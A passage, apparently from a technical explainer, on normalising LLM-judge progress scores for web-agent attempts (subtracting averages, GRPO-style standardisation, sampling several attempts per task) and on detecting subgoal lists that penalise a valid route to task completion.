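| Profile, first attempt | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Profile, second attempt | 1.00 | +0.25 | 0.80 | +0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

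Subtracting the average removes the constant error. With the route error, the only attempt that finished the task gets no advantage, and an unfinished forum attempt scores highest. Training on these scores would discourage the profile route even though it works.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, also removes differences in scale, such as when a judge compresses all its scores on one task into half the range. But it can magnify noise, because a small difference then counts as much as a large one, as with the planted bonuses described earlier.

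Comparing scores within each task requires several attempts per task. Four attempts per instruction would increase MiRA's total from 2,400 to 9,600. This comparison also cannot correct for unequal subgoals, because every attempt at a task uses the same list of subgoals, so an agent that likes one post and stops still scores 0.75.

A developer can look for route errors without labelling every step. When people or the benchmark's rules have confirmed that an attempt succeeded, its progress should be 1 whichever route the agent took. If successful forum attempts average four marks out of four and successful profile attempts average two, the subgoal list or the judge is penalising the profile route. The developer can then replace the first two subgoals with a single result, such as "Reach the user's posts in the forum", and have the judge mark the stored attempts again.
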